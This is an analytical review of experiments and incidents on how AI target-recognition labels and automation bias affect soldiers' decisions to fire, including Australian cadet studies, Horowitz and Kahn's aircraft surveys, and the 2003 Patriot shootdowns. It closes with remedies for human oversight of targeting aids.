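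Part of the difference may come from the study's design. Each block of scenes had 36 objects that were marked or could have been, and in the false-mark group, wrongly marked houses replaced real tanks. At the lowest reliability, this group had 9 tanks to find, while the other group had 36. People miss more targets when targets are rare, as in the cancer-search research, so some of the extra misses might have occurred even without false marks. Rarity doesn't explain the rise in wrong clicks as easily, because people usually report fewer targets when targets are rare.

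The aid did not reduce wrong clicks at any level of reliability, even 100 per cent. At best, it left the number unchanged. This fits the difference between the two gains, although telling a tank from a house tests only classification.

A gunner often has other work to do, and that affects which of a targeting aid's errors harm his performance most. Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, simulated a gunner in an armoured vehicle who also ran a ground robot and handled messages. The software warned him of hostile targets with a mark on the screen and a vibration that showed the direction. It tended to give false warnings in some conditions and to miss targets in others.

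False warnings hurt performance more among participants who rated themselves good at controlling their attention, while missed targets hurt it more among those who rated themselves poor at it. The second effect may arise because people who struggle to divide their attention depend more on the warnings, so they do worse when one doesn't come. An army therefore can't use an average result to choose a safer setting for every gunner.

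An earlier experiment by the same researchers used warnings that were always right. The gunners found more hostile targets and did better at their other tasks, but noticed fewer neutral figures, which the software did not mark. Chen and Terrence attribute the missed neutral figures to gunners looking at the gunnery screen less because they trusted the warnings to tell them when to look. This need not increase deliberate fire at the wrong target, since a gunner can't aim at a bystander he hasn't noticed. It could increase the danger from stray fire, because he won't know to hold fire when a bystander is standing behind an enemy.

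Chen and Terrence also cite a review which found that an aid that is right less than about 70 per cent of the time is worse than none. The experiments here don't support one limit for every aid. The less reliable friend signal on the rifle range had a nominal reliability of 60 per cent because it recognised three of the five friends, but it still helped. "Unknown" was the correct answer for all 10 enemies, so the signal was wrong about only 2 of the 15 targets. It also never identified an enemy as a friend, so soldiers could rely completely on a "friend" signal. They can't rely on a targeting box in the same way if it sometimes marks a house or a civilian.

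### Showing how sure the machine is

Software could display its estimate of whether a figure is hostile instead of a plain box. Gardony, Whitig and Okano tested this with 36 active-duty soldiers and analysed results from 29 (*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, 2024). They reused the virtual checkpoint and compared a plain box with two displays that added an estimate, one as a bar that filled up and the other as a row of ten dots. An estimate of 80 per cent filled eight dots. The estimates changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure came closer.

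The researchers expected the estimates to reduce mistakes, and the dots to work best. They found little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate. For distant figures in clear camouflage, the results even suggest that the estimates did harm:

| Display | "Enemy" decisions that were wrong | "Friendly" decisions that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain box | 18% | 38% |
| Box and bar | 39% | 39% |
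| Box and dots | 33% | 37% |

For figures that started farther away, soldiers who saw only a plain box were careful about calling someone an enemy, so their "enemy" decisions were wrong less often than their "friendly" ones. That difference disappeared when the screen showed either of the machine's estimates. Gardony and colleagues conclude that the soldiers relied more on the machine when they could not see the figure well. The machine's estimates were also least accurate then. For figures that started closer, the soldiers stayed careful with all three displays.

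The first column shows the share of "enemy" decisions that were wrong, not the share of friends shot, and its figures are based on few observations. The researchers compared "enemy" with "friendly" decisions within each display, but did not directly test whether one display produced more wrong "enemy" decisions than another. The published uncertainty range for the column's 39 per cent figure is 1 to 22 per cent, so at least one of those numbers must be a misprint. The result does not prove that such displays cause wrong shots, but it is a reason to test them further before fitting them to a weapon.

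Pace may have affected errors more than any display did. To encourage quick decisions, the researchers added a running score and a small chance that the enemy would shoot first. The average response time fell from 15.7 seconds in their 2022 experiment to 3.3 seconds. For figures in clear camouflage, errors rose from 6.6 per cent to about 27 per cent. The two experiments used different soldiers and somewhat different versions of the task, so haste may not explain the whole increase. Still, the increase is far larger than any improvement from the boxes in either experiment. That matters if a buyer judges a turret aid by how much sooner the crew fires.

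### What carries over to a turret

| Experiment | People and task | Aid | Effect on finding or engaging enemies | Effect on identification or wrong shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kogler, 2003 | 12 soldiers, live fire | Simulated friend signal | No clear change | Friends fired at fell from 83 of 180 to 38, or to none if the aid was fully reliable |
| Chen and Terrence, 2008 | Simulated vehicle gunner with other tasks | Warnings with errors | Harm from false or missed warnings depended on the person | Earlier test with perfect warnings: fewer neutral figures noticed |
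| Bryant and Smith, 2011, first experiment | 24 volunteers, simulator | Friend signal or live map | More enemies shot | Fewer friends shot |
| Bryant and Smith, 2011, second experiment | 24 volunteers, simulator | Map ten seconds late | No clear change from live map | More friends shot than with live map |
| Reiner and colleagues, 2017 | 28 soldiers, virtual reality | Cues, some favouring one side | Better, especially at night | Better for marked figures; readiness to call them hostile followed the software's bias |
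| Monfort and colleagues, 2018 | 140 students and online workers, clicking on tanks | Marks with errors | Worse with false marks | More wrong clicks with false marks; no reduction at any reliability |
| Gardony and colleagues, 2022 | 40 soldiers, virtual reality | Box or glow | Target spotted no faster | No clear change |
| Gardony and colleagues, 2024 | 29 soldiers, virtual reality | Box with threat estimate | Not tested against no aid | No clear change overall; possible harm at a distance |

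The best-supported result for a turret is that a working friend signal prevents fire at friends who carry the device. The effect was large in tests with soldiers using live ammunition, and a simulator experiment supported the result. It applies only to friends with the device and does not extend to recognition software that judges a figure by its appearance. The Army had also developed a version for vehicles, the Battlefield Combat Identification System. Bryant and Smith report that it responded to the gunner in less than a second, with a light in the sight for a friend or a spoken "unknown" if no reply came.

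The evidence for boxes and labels is weaker, and the results are mixed. People in these experiments mostly looked at a whole scene from where they stood or sat. Detection cues might help remote gunners more, because their view is narrow, but false marks might also hurt their performance more, because they often look at distant things they can't easily check. Australian experiments on remote gunners come closer to this task.

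The soldiers on the rifle range had to decide before a silhouette dropped out of sight. Without an aid, a gunner under armour who takes longer to look might make fewer mistakes than the unaided soldiers did, which would leave less for an aid to improve. He does not have that extra time against a fast drone, so the results from hurried soldiers are the better guide in that case.

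## Do on-screen labels change whom a remote gunner shoots?

In the experiments closest to a turret gunner's job, on-screen labels made no clear difference to whom officer cadets shot, but what the target was holding mattered a lot. When a person held only a camera with a long lens, the cadets usually shot them.

The University of New South Wales ran these experiments in 2024 at the Australian Defence Force Academy, which trains officers for all three services. The Australian Army Research Centre published the full account, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues.

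### What the cadets saw

Each cadet played a gunner who operated a remote weapon turret from a shelter 500 metres from a checkpoint, covering colleagues on foot. In the briefing, cadets learned that civilians in the area also carried weapons, so a weapon alone did not make someone an enemy. Cadets could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. They watched clips of about 20 seconds, moved a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to shoot.

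The researchers filmed two series of clips with actors. In the first, a stranger carrying a rifle or a camera, and wearing military or civilian clothes, came out of a cabin and approached one of the gunner's colleagues. In the second, a man or a woman walked past a colleague with a gun or a phone. Each combination came in three versions, with correct, incorrect or no labels, making 12 clips per series. The labels imitated those of Athena AI, a commercial Australian recognition program, but no software was running.

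Each cadet saw six clips from each series in random order. A decision counted as correct if the cadet shot a person with a rifle or gun, or spared a person with a camera or phone.

In August, 54 cadets saw clear footage, and the labels seemed to have no effect. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need help. In September they showed darker, blurred versions of the clips to 27 other cadets.

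### The camera mattered more than the label

The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how each feature of a clip changed the chance of a correct decision. The model adds up a number for each feature and converts the total, x, into a probability:

chance of a correct decision = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

For the first series in clear footage, x starts at 0.84. A rifle adds 1.72 and a camera subtracts 1.72. Military clothing adds 0.27, and an incorrect label subtracts 0.14. The total for a person in military clothing with a rifle and an incorrect label is 2.69, which gives a chance of about 94 per cent. Replacing the rifle with a camera lowers the total to −0.75 and the chance to 32 per cent. These are the published results, all for clips with incorrect labels:

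| Person in the clip | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Military clothing, rifle | 93.69% | 87.26% |
| Civilian clothing, rifle | 89.61% | 87.75% |
| Military clothing, camera | 32.14% | 19.55% |
| Woman, gun | 91.85% | 95.90% |
| Man, gun | 97.14% | 99.17% |
| Woman, phone | 86.37% | 73.77% |

The chance of shooting a harmless person with a camera was 68 per cent, rising to 80 per cent in blurred footage. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues blame the camera's unusual shape, which they chose because unfamiliar objects also turn up in real operations.

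The cadets did slightly better with men than with women in the second series. The paper's text reverses this result. It also describes the starting case for that series as a man, but the published percentages fit only if it was a woman. The series reused a few actors, so the difference may come from how particular people moved rather than from their gender.

Labels had no statistically significant effect in either series or either round. The published percentages for switching labels are unreliable, however, because they appear to contain an arithmetical slip. The model uses two numbers to describe the three kinds of label, and the researchers seem to have changed only one of them at a time, which produces combinations that match no clip. Recalculating from the published estimates gives these chances of correctly holding fire, for a person in military clothing with a camera and a woman with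 a phone:

| Clip | Incorrect label | Correct label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, clear | 32% | 35% | 39% |
| Camera, blurred | 20% | 16% | 9% |
| Phone, clear | 86% | 93% | 88% |
| Phone, blurred | 74% | 69% | 79% |

The cadets did better with correct labels than with incorrect ones only in clear footage, where they should have needed labels least. If they had followed the labels, they would have done better with the correct ones in every row. In blurred footage they did better with incorrect labels, probably by chance.

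### Did the cadets hesitate or fire too readily?

According to the text of *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, cadets viewing clear footage were correct 96.1 per cent of the time when they should have held fire, but only 68.9 per cent when they should have fired. For blurred footage, it gives 86.0 and 62.8 per cent. The researchers conclude that the cadets tended to hesitate before firing.

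The other published figures point to the opposite conclusion. Cadets made the correct decision in 77.6 per cent of all clear clips. If w is the share of clips that showed a weapon, the prose requires

68.9 × w + 96.1 × (1 − w) = 77.6

which makes w 68 per cent. The same sum for blurred footage gives 72 per cent. But half the clips in each series showed a weapon, and each cadet saw a balanced selection. The prose also conflicts with the model, in which cadets nearly always shot people with rifles and guns and made most of their mistakes over the camera.

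The caption of the chart that holds these percentages offers a way out, since it says the chart divides the results by what the participant decided. On that reading, 68.9 per cent is the share of shots that were correct, and 96.1 per cent is the share of decisions to hold fire that were correct. Weapons then appear in 48 per cent of the clear clips and 49 per cent of the blurred ones, close to the half that the design calls for. The following counts reproduce the published percentages:

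| | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Fired at a person with a weapon | 304 | 145 |
| Fired at a person with a camera or phone | 137 | 86 |
| Held fire at a person with a weapon | 8 | 13 |
| Held fire at a person with a camera or phone | 199 | 80 |
| Hit rate | 97% | 92% |
| False-alarm rate | 41% | 52% |
| Wrong share of shots | 31% | 37% |

This is an inference from the published numbers that the researchers do not draw themselves. But in *Promotion of OP 40*, a short Australian Army Research Centre article about the project, they write that many participants shot the person with the long-lens camera and had probably mistaken the camera for a rifle. That is much more consistent with 137 wrong shots than with a reluctance to fire.

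The difference matters to anyone using the study to design training or software. An army that believed its gunners were hesitating might want an aid that encouraged them to shoot, when the cadets' main problem was shooting harmless people. In clear footage, the cadets got about 39 per cent of the camera-and-rifle clips wrong but only about 6 per cent of the phone-and-gun clips, so they seem to have misread one object rather than fired at everything.

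A second chart also seems to have the wrong description. The paper presents it as accuracy in the first series under each kind of label: 78.6 per cent with correct labels, 78.2 with none and 75.9 with incorrect ones. These can't be results for the first series alone, because cadets got only 61 per cent of the clear clips in that series right. The three figures average 77.6 per cent, exactly the combined accuracy for both series. For blurred footage, the chart's figures of 72.2, 69.4 and 66.7 per cent also average to the combined accuracy. The chart therefore almost certainly pools the two series, so it doesn't show how badly the cadets did with the camera under every kind of label.

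### How large an effect could the study have missed?

Labels could affect whom a gunner shoots even if an experiment finds no statistically significant effect. The published standard errors, which measure how much an estimate would vary if the researchers repeated the experiment, show how large an effect the experiment could have missed.

The model predicts that cadets shoot the person in military clothing who has a camera 68 times in 100 when the footage is clear and the label is incorrect. With a correct label, the 95 per cent range is 47 to 79 times in 100, if the different labels were evenly spread over the clips. In blurred footage, the prediction is 80 with an incorrect label, and the range is 66 to 94 with a correct one. The experiment could therefore have missed an important effect, because a correct label might have prevented about 20 wrong shots in every 100 encounters with this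 person or caused about 10 more.

These ranges are rough because they depend on the prediction for incorrect labels being exact and on a label helping equally with a camera and a rifle. The blurred round is less precise than the other because it had half as many cadets, although the researchers most expected labels to help in that round.

One label result was also close to statistical significance. In the blurred camera-and-rifle clips, cadets did worse with no label than their average across all three label conditions. The estimate is about 1.8 times its standard error. The paper does not mark it as significant, but does mark the effect of clothing in clear footage, which has the same ratio. Neither meets the usual threshold of 1.96, though both would pass a more lenient test that looks for an effect in only one direction. The no-label result may still be due to chance, because the paper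 reports eight label estimates, and the probability that at least one would be this large if labels had no effect is roughly 50%.

The analysis could also miss a change in response bias, because the researchers modelled whether each decision was correct, not whether the cadet fired. If labels made cadets more willing to shoot everyone, as identification aids did with Bryant and Smith's volunteers, the extra hits and extra false alarms would roughly cancel out in a balanced set of clips, and the model would show no effect. Testing for this would require the number of shots at each object under each kind of label, which the paper does not give.

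### Good reasons to ignore these labels

The cadets may have ignored these labels because they were unreliable. The percentages for blurred footage correspond to 78, 75 and 72 correct decisions out of 108, so each cadet probably saw four clips with correct labels, four with incorrect labels and four with none, making half the labels wrong. A label that is right half the time is no better than guessing between a weapon and something harmless, so a sensible gunner would disregard it.

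The cadets had also been warned that the labels might mislead them. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that this warning may have made them sceptical from the start. Many cadets said afterwards that they stopped trusting the labels once they noticed the first mistake. Four of the eight labels were wrong and the order was random, so almost four cadets in five would have seen a wrong label by their second labelled clip.

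The evidence for this loss of trust comes from written comments, and the researchers did not measure whether labels affected decisions more before the first error than after it. The cadets may also have misjudged which labels were wrong. A cadet who had mistaken the camera for a rifle would have seen a correct "camera" label as an error and an incorrect label as confirmation.

After each clip, the cadets also said whether they felt they had made the right decision. Their confidence was somewhat lower after wrong decisions but still very high, whatever the label. It was higher in the blurred round than in the clear one, although accuracy was lower. High confidence helps to explain the null result, since a gunner who feels sure about what he sees has little reason to consult a label. But it does not show that the cadets judged well, since those who had just shot someone with a camera mostly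 felt they had done the right thing.

The cadets did report some influence from the labels. In clear footage, 29.1 per cent of answers about correct labels described a positive effect on the decision and 19.1 per cent a negative one. For incorrect labels, 19.4 per cent were positive and 34.2 per cent negative. The cadets reported effects more often in blurred footage, where 45.2 per cent of answers about incorrect labels described a negative one. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely on labels more when they can't see well. The decisions don't support that, because blurred clips with incorrect labels had the highest accuracy of the three. People may have felt helped when a label agreed with them and hindered when it didn't, without changing what they did.

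### How close was this to a real turret?

The experiment reproduced the basic arrangement of a turret, with a distant gunner, a screen and a decision about one person. More than half the participants in each round thought the scenes completely or mostly realistic. But only nine of the 54 cadets in the first round and one of the 27 in the second had operated a remote weapon system.

Several cadets found the clips too slow, and nobody was in danger. With 20 seconds to watch one obvious stranger, they could make up their own minds before a label became useful. A real gunner may have to search a crowded scene for hours, and a label may then help mainly by drawing attention to something the gunner hasn't noticed. The experiment could hardly have measured that benefit, since the objects of interest were visible from the start. The actors' uniforms also gave no clue to their side, so the cadets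 judged hostile intent but not whether the stranger was a friend.

Cadets were also told to wait for hostile intent, but the published scoring rule did not check whether they had waited. The actor revealed their intent only near the end, by producing a rifle, gun, camera or phone. A shot fired before then would still count as correct if the actor later produced a rifle. The researchers recorded the mouse clicks but did not report in the paper how many cadets fired too soon.

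The researchers spread the incorrect mock labels evenly over the clips, so a label was no more likely to be wrong about the camera than about the phone. But real recognition software might well mistake a long lens for a rifle, as the cadets did, and its errors would then overlap with the gunner's.

The comparison between the two rounds is also weaker evidence about blurring than it seems, because the groups differed in other ways. The second group contained more second-year cadets, and 33 per cent of its members had experience with similar scenarios, compared with 11 per cent in the first. Fewer of them had taken the academy's course in military ethics. The researchers recommend longer and more ambiguous scenes under time pressure, with labels that are right about 80 per cent of the time.

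### The pilot and a contrasting result

*The Ethics of Vision AI on the Battlefield* (Molloy, Huybers and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2023 pilot study that used real vision software. Actors performed scenes in front of a camera on a disabled remote turret, and the software labelled the picture. An operator elsewhere then pressed a disabled firing button or held fire. Their poster gives no results for the operators, but it notes that such software sometimes fails to recognise weapons painted in unusual colours.

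In the local news report *Gunning for an edge*, McLaughlin (2023) identifies the software as Athena AI and writes that participants worked without it on one day and with it on the next. A change between the days would be weak evidence about the labels, because if the same people took part on both days, they had already practised by the time they got the software, and if not, the two groups may have differed.

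The team later wrote that the pilot had suggested labels had some influence, which the 2024 experiments did not confirm. The 2024 design separated the effect of labels from other features of the scene much better, so it deserves more weight on that point. The pilot's advantage was that it used real software, which made its own mistakes. The two studies also tested different things, so the second doesn't show that the first was wrong.

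The later article by Dobos and colleagues reports the same 81 cadets and the same estimates, so it adds no independent confirmation. It uses those results to challenge an assumption shared by both sides of the ethical debate, that soldiers will pay attention to targeting aids. Optimists expect the aids to reduce civilian deaths, and pessimists expect soldiers to trust them too much. The cadets' indifference is a fair reason to test the assumption but doesn't refute it, because the 28 soldiers in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* did adjust their judgements to the software's bias.

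*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two experiments in which participants identified targets as enemies or civilian allies, and a robot then commented on their choice. The robot's comments were random, but they made identifications about 20 per cent less accurate in both experiments. Participants were more willing to change their minds when their first answer had been wrong, and less willing to reclassify an ally as an enemy than an enemy as an ally.

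Random advice did harm in the robot study, while labels that were wrong half the time made no measurable difference to the Australian cadets. This is possibly because the robot responded directly to each person's answer and let them change it, whereas the Australian labels only appeared on the screen, where a cadet could overlook them. A turret that presents a target for the operator to approve would be harder to ignore than a label.

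## When does an operator catch the machine's mistake?

An operator who approves each shot can stop the machine's errors only by noticing them and refusing to fire. To do that reliably, he needs evidence that the machine hasn't used, time to look at it, the skill to identify the target and the authority to refuse. The turret must also hold fire when he is unsure or doesn't answer.

### What a single button provides

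When the operator only presses a button to confirm the machine's choices, he and the software judge the same image, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. In the earlier hypothetical example, shared mistakes raised the number of wrong shots from about 2 to 18. A wide view, a map of friendly units or a radio call could give the operator new evidence, but he can press the button without using any of them.

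An operator can approve a shot within a second. He has little choice when the target is a fast drone. He may have minutes to decide when it is a figure beside a wall, but the habit of approving quickly may carry over.

Someone who can't tell a friendly vehicle from an enemy one can press the button as easily as an expert, so pressing it doesn't show that the operator can identify targets. An expert may also lose that skill if the software always identifies vehicles for him.

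The operator has the authority to refuse a shot by not pressing the fire button, but whether he feels free to do so depends on what his unit rewards. If it rewards fast engagements, as the Pentagon's call for recognition aids does, pausing to radio the commander counts against him.

A fire button provides the right default, because the gun does not fire unless someone presses it. Some systems instead fire unless a person intervenes. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, Raytheon has described its Patriot missile system as having automated operations with "man-in-the-loop (human) override". A buyer therefore needs to ask whether "in the loop" means that a person must approve the shot or only that a person can stop it.

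### How supervision fails

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two errors that automation bias can cause. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, for example by approving a shot at a farmer whom the software has marked as a threat. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software gave no alert, for example by overlooking a fighter it did not mark. A confirmation button can guard only against errors of commission, because the operator has nothing to confirm when the software misses a target.

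Operators may also pay less attention the longer a system works well. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) argue in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* that regular use builds trust until people hand over responsibility and turn their attention elsewhere. They ran no experiment, but a review that Kahn and colleagues cite supports part of the argument. It found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

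Better software can weaken the human check and still reduce wrong shots. Suppose an aid wrongly flags 40 harmless targets and the operator catches 30 of them, or 75 per cent, which leaves 10 wrong shots. An improved aid wrongly flags only 10, but the operator has grown complacent and catches 2, or 20 per cent, which leaves 8. If the improved aid then moves to a place where it makes 40 false alarms and the operator still catches 20 per cent, there will be 32 wrong shots.

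Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite research in which people's distrust grew after a system failed, even if it was normally very reliable. A gunner who has seen the software mark a chimney as a target might later dismiss a correct drone alert. The Australian cadets had better reason for distrust, since half of the labels they saw were wrong.

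### How often does bad advice overturn a good answer?

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants used features such as the shape of the wing tips and tail to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and some features partly or wholly hidden.

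In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice, and could then change their answer. The researchers told them the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser was either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The advice was random, so it contradicted about half of all first answers. If people rarely changed an answer that the advice supported, they switched in nearly half of the rounds where it contradicted them.

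This doesn't necessarily show automation bias. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. Those who got every practice round wrong later changed their answer after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right.

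People with a little background in AI deferred to it most. Their estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice peaked at 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that slight knowledge makes people overconfident in the machine, but their measure includes changes for the better as well as for the worse.

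For people who had done poorly in practice, an appendix separates changes that corrected a mistake from changes that replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Among those with the least AI background, only about 50 per cent of the changes corrected a mistake, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. Someone who guessed and then changed answers indiscriminately would also score about 50 per cent, so the people with the least background showed no sign of telling good advice from bad.

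In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
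| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds in which a person switched to a wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Estimated chance of switching when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the last row are about twice as high as those in the row above because they leave out rounds with correct advice. They still include people whose first answer was already wrong, so they had no correct answer to change. If first answers were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice led the cadets to change roughly one correct answer in nine and the public roughly one in three.

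The cadets' better skill may explain part of the gap. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for scores in five practice rounds, but those scores are a crude measure of skill. The public also took the survey three years before the cadets and came from nine countries. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps, but accept that they haven't proved it. The paper also gives inconsistent rates for how often people changed their answers overall. Its tables give 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, while its text gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent. The cadets changed their answers less often in both sets of figures.

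The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent compared with 4.6 per cent). Describing the adviser as tested made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as well-judged trust, but the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so the description misled them. A gunner who sensibly trusts test results can be misled in the same way if the supplier tested the software in the wrong conditions.

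The paper also reports that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, at about 45 per cent among both cadets and the public. That figure appears to count everyone who received correct advice and kept their answer, even if it was already right. Only about half of the rounds had correct advice, so 45 per cent of all rounds is about nine tenths of the rounds in which aversion was possible. Most of those cadets were probably agreeing with the machine. The figure therefore doesn't show that cadets often rejected good advice, or that they did so as often as the public.

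### What a survey leaves out

The participants in both surveys judged the aircraft before they saw any advice, whereas a turret's software may draw a box around a target before the gunner has looked at it. The participants had to call every aircraft friendly or hostile, and couldn't wait, ask someone or hold fire. Nobody was shooting at them, and they hadn't spent hours watching with nothing happening before an alert.

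The surveys also couldn't measure errors of omission, because people without advice had no chance to revise their answer. The advice was wrong about half the time, far more often than an army would accept. A gunner who has seen 200 correct alerts in a row might be much more likely than the cadets to approve a false alarm, so their 8 per cent is not an estimate of how often a gunner would do so.

People deferred much more in the robot experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They saw eight pictures for about two thirds of a second each, each with an enemy or civilian symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had. When the robot disagreed at random, people reversed their answer 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67 per cent in the second (423 participants).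 In the second experiment, their final answers were right in only 41 per cent of the disagreements, which is worse than guessing.

The robot had told people it could make mistakes. A version that only displayed its verdict in a text box still changed people's answers 65 per cent of the time, so the robot's humanlike manner explains little of the effect. People who kept their answer after the robot agreed became about 16 percentage points more confident, although the robot agreed at random and its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

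The results probably differ from the cadets' largely because of the evidence people could check. In the easier aircraft rounds, they could compare visible features with a guide, whereas in the robot experiments the symbol was gone even when they looked at the picture again. People who held firm had been more confident at the outset, averaging 66 per cent in the first experiment, compared with 49 per cent for those who gave way. A gunner looking at a blurred shape at the edge of his camera's range is in a situation closer to that of the volunteers in the robot experiments. However, the volunteers weren't soldiers, and the researchers didn't design the memory task to resemble military identification.

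### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft that their computers had labelled as enemy missiles, killing three airmen. The Patriot uses radar to track aircraft and missiles, and launches interceptor missiles at them.

The first aircraft hit was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry. As the aircraft began to descend, the Patriot crew's screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, flying straight at them. The crew sent a friend-identification signal and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's identification device had lost power without warning the aircrew. The Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired at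 the aircraft.

The computer's criteria for recognising a hostile missile already included the lack of a reply, so when the crew took the missing reply as confirmation, they were partly counting the same fact twice. A second kind of signal might have identified the aircraft, but the battery hadn't loaded the codes for it. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew also lacked a wider view of the airspace, which might have shown them that a friendly aircraft was returning.

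The inquiry found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered general threats but did not focus on recognising false alarms. If the crew that shot down the Tornado had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. The crew nevertheless followed their rules for self-defence, and US investigators found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

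On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Two Patriot batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Investigators found that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but the published summary didn't explain how. A later Center for Naval Analyses study, quoted by Brookings, concluded that the operator approved the machine's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him".

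The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, traced part of the problem to how the Army had set up the Patriot. Its largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but the crews faced only nine ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Two of the 11 engagements, about 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft, even though almost every friendly flight passed without being fired on. The board recommended more operator oversight and control, with changes to software, displays and training.

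Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who helped study the incidents, doubts in *Patriot Wars* that people can supervise such a system well. In a passage that Brookings quotes, he writes that designers automate a task because the machine should do it better than a person, yet they leave a person to notice when the machine does it badly.

Ding (2024) puts more weight on decisions made long before the war. He counts the Patriot shootdowns among four military accidents in which procurement officials' and contractors' choices about software development were central to the risk, though he doesn't deny that people at the scene also made errors. The two explanations are compatible, since the operators accepted wrong labels and the inquiry blamed overly broad criteria for producing one of them.

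The Army later required crews to engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides when to fire. This rule can fail when the computer misclassifies a target, because crews may still engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. It might not have saved either jet, since the computers had classified them as missiles of those types.

A turret gunner has one large advantage over a Patriot crew because he can see the target on camera, and may notice a tractor's shape or a child beside a man. The Patriot's screen shows the computer's conclusions as icons, so its operator can't see the target itself, according to MIT Technology Review. The gunner's advantage shrinks with distance, because a drone that covers a few pixels gives him little more to examine than an icon would. He may also have less time than the minute the Patriot crew had to judge the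 Tornado. And he fires at targets close to the ground, where bystanders are a greater concern than they were for the Patriot crew.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

**Judging before seeing the label.** Searching an image before the software's marks appeared helped people in the cancer-detection experiment. But participants in the aircraft and robot experiments also gave their own answer first, and many then abandoned it. Recording the first answer would protect more people if disagreeing with the software had a fixed consequence. For instance, an army could allow a gunner to cancel a shot because of the software's label, but not to fire because of it. If he judged a figure harmless and the software marked it hostile, he would hold fire until he had new evidence. The experiments didn't test this rule, and it would keep him from firing at some enemies whom the software had identified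 correctly.

Showing soldiers threat estimates brought no clear benefit in the virtual checkpoint experiment and may have made them less cautious about distant figures. Gardony and colleagues mention that software could instead withhold a label when its uncertainty is too high, leaving the gunner to judge for himself. This works only if the software's uncertainty estimates are reliable.

**Training on the machine's errors.** The Tornado inquiry indirectly supports training operators on the machine's errors, since it listed the crew's training among the contributory factors. The comparison with West Point cadets is also encouraging, but general education about AI differs from practice with a particular turret's mistakes. Warnings alone helped the mine hunters with a biased aid but not the volunteers with a delayed map, who still didn't know where friendly forces were. Training should therefore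 teach a gunner what else to check, as well as when to doubt the label. It could include enough false alarms that he doesn't come to expect every alert to be right.

A review that Kahn and colleagues cite also found that the most effective displays prompted people to question the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow could make misplaced trust more likely.

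A second observer can help catch a mistake, as when a commander with a second screen helped Specialist Cline hold his fire in Afghanistan. But when White's jet came into view, a second Patriot battery made the same mistake as the first. Two crews with the same kind of radar and software are likely to share errors, as are two people looking at the same boxed image. An observer is more useful if he has a different camera angle, has a link to neighbouring units or cannot see the software's label. He also needs the authority to stop the shot, since a junior soldier may not contradict a commander who has already called the target hostile.

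**Slower confirmation for doubtful targets.** The paper on the robot experiments suggests making people deliberate before they see a recommendation, or showing it only on request. It cites an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust among people planning healthy meals, but the researchers haven't tested them on decisions to kill. The Tornado case gives a different reason to wait, because a few more seconds of flight would probably have changed the computer's own classification.

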